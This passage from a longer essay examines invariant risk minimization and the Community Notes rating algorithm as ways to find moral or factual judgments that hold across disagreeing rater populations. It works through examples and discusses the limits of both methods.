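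A moral version could treat rater pools as environments. It would keep features that affect Swedish and Jordanian verdicts equally, perhaps whether someone suffers, and ignore those that matter to only one population, perhaps whether the act breaks a religious rule. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) applies a related idea to preference fine-tuning. Its algorithm looks for the groups of data on which a model's performance differs most, then trains the model to narrow the gap. Because the algorithm chooses the groups itself, they needn't match rater populations.

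Peters and colleagues assume that a new environment doesn't change how the outcome responds to its causes. Rater pools from different cultures may violate this assumption, for example if one culture gives more weight to loyalty relative to honesty than the other does. Their method might then find nothing that holds in both populations, even if one of them is right.

IRM has also had less success outside its first experiments. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped invent IRM, compared methods for coping with new environments on seven datasets. Ordinary training, done carefully, performed as well as the best of these methods. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives one reason. It proves that, in a simple linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments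 than features whose link with the answer varies. With fewer environments, IRM relies on some of those features. In more complicated models, a predictor can look almost perfect in training and then get nearly everything wrong when those links reverse.

The theorem doesn't cover comparisons of moral verdicts, but the same worry applies to the four-model design. Two populations can differ in religion, wealth, law, schooling and other ways, and a single pair can't show which of these differences would leave the verdicts unchanged. The five-point margin doesn't cover this uncertainty, since it reflects only the choice of cases. Once the researchers have enough cases, they would learn more from adding a third text or rater pool than from adding more cases.

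In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still argues that we should judge truth by invariance. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared many times in a language model's training text, the model would probably repeat it, but we should believe it only if independent sources agreed. Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited, and quotes a philosopher of science who says there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

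Comparing environments can't reveal a bias they all share. IRM could reject color in the digit experiment only because color matched the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other. If it had been 80 percent in both, IRM would have relied on color and failed the test, as ordinary training did. Similarly, if every rater pool excuses harmful omissions to the same degree, "the person only failed to act" will look like a reliable moral feature. A dialogue at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper makes the general point that a labeling habit shared across environments also produces a stable relationship.

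### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes on posts that may be misleading, and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe an algorithm that predicts user u's rating of note n as

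predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the rater's leniency. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from the ratings alone. The product fᵤfₙ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The term iₙ is the note's appeal beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, and X shows the note publicly if iₙ is at least 0.40.

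The algorithm chooses values that keep both the prediction errors and the values small. It penalizes large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large values of the viewpoint terms fᵤ and fₙ (0.15 against 0.03), so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

Suppose μ is 0.4, every rater has a leniency of 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. The real algorithm estimates all these values together, but holding them fixed lets us work out three notes by hand.

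| Ratings | Rated helpful | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Three "helpful" from the −1 side, three "unhelpful" from the +1 side | 50% | −0.50 | 0.10 | No |
| Six raters from the −1 side, all "helpful" | 100% | −0.50 | 0.10 | No |

The note with six ratings from one side stays hidden even though every rater liked it. Each rating is 0.6 above μ, which either the note's general appeal or its viewpoint could explain. Because the penalty on general appeal is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the algorithm assigns about 0.5 to viewpoint and only 0.1 to appeal.

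The method works fairly well for its purpose. In a survey experiment, people who saw a note the algorithm selected were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. On Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share the posts. In an earlier survey, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes that at least 84 percent of raters had called helpful.

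However, these results measure whether notes persuaded people, not whether the notes were true. The notes also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the posts were. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did.

The algorithm can't settle a moral disagreement, because verdicts on opposite sides would both get ratings like those of the divisive note. But its viewpoint scores could help researchers choose rater pools for the four-model experiment. Much moral disagreement occurs within countries, so separating raters who have repeatedly disagreed with each other might produce clearer opposing majorities than grouping raters by nationality.

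Raters at opposite ends of the algorithm's scale can still share a prejudice. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official version still has only one viewpoint dimension, so people far apart on it may have the same religion, nationality or economic interests. Wojcik and colleagues recognized that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

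One safeguard could make this worse. The 2022 version of the algorithm first gave notes provisional labels, then discarded raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 percent of the time. This filter and a check on the notes that raters had written themselves removed about half of the raters. The filter was meant to keep out careless or malicious users, but it would also remove someone who was right to reject a popular mistake.

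The equation has no term for whether a note is true. If ancient Athenians from opposing political factions had all rated a note defending infanticide as helpful, it would have scored 0.59 and been shown publicly.
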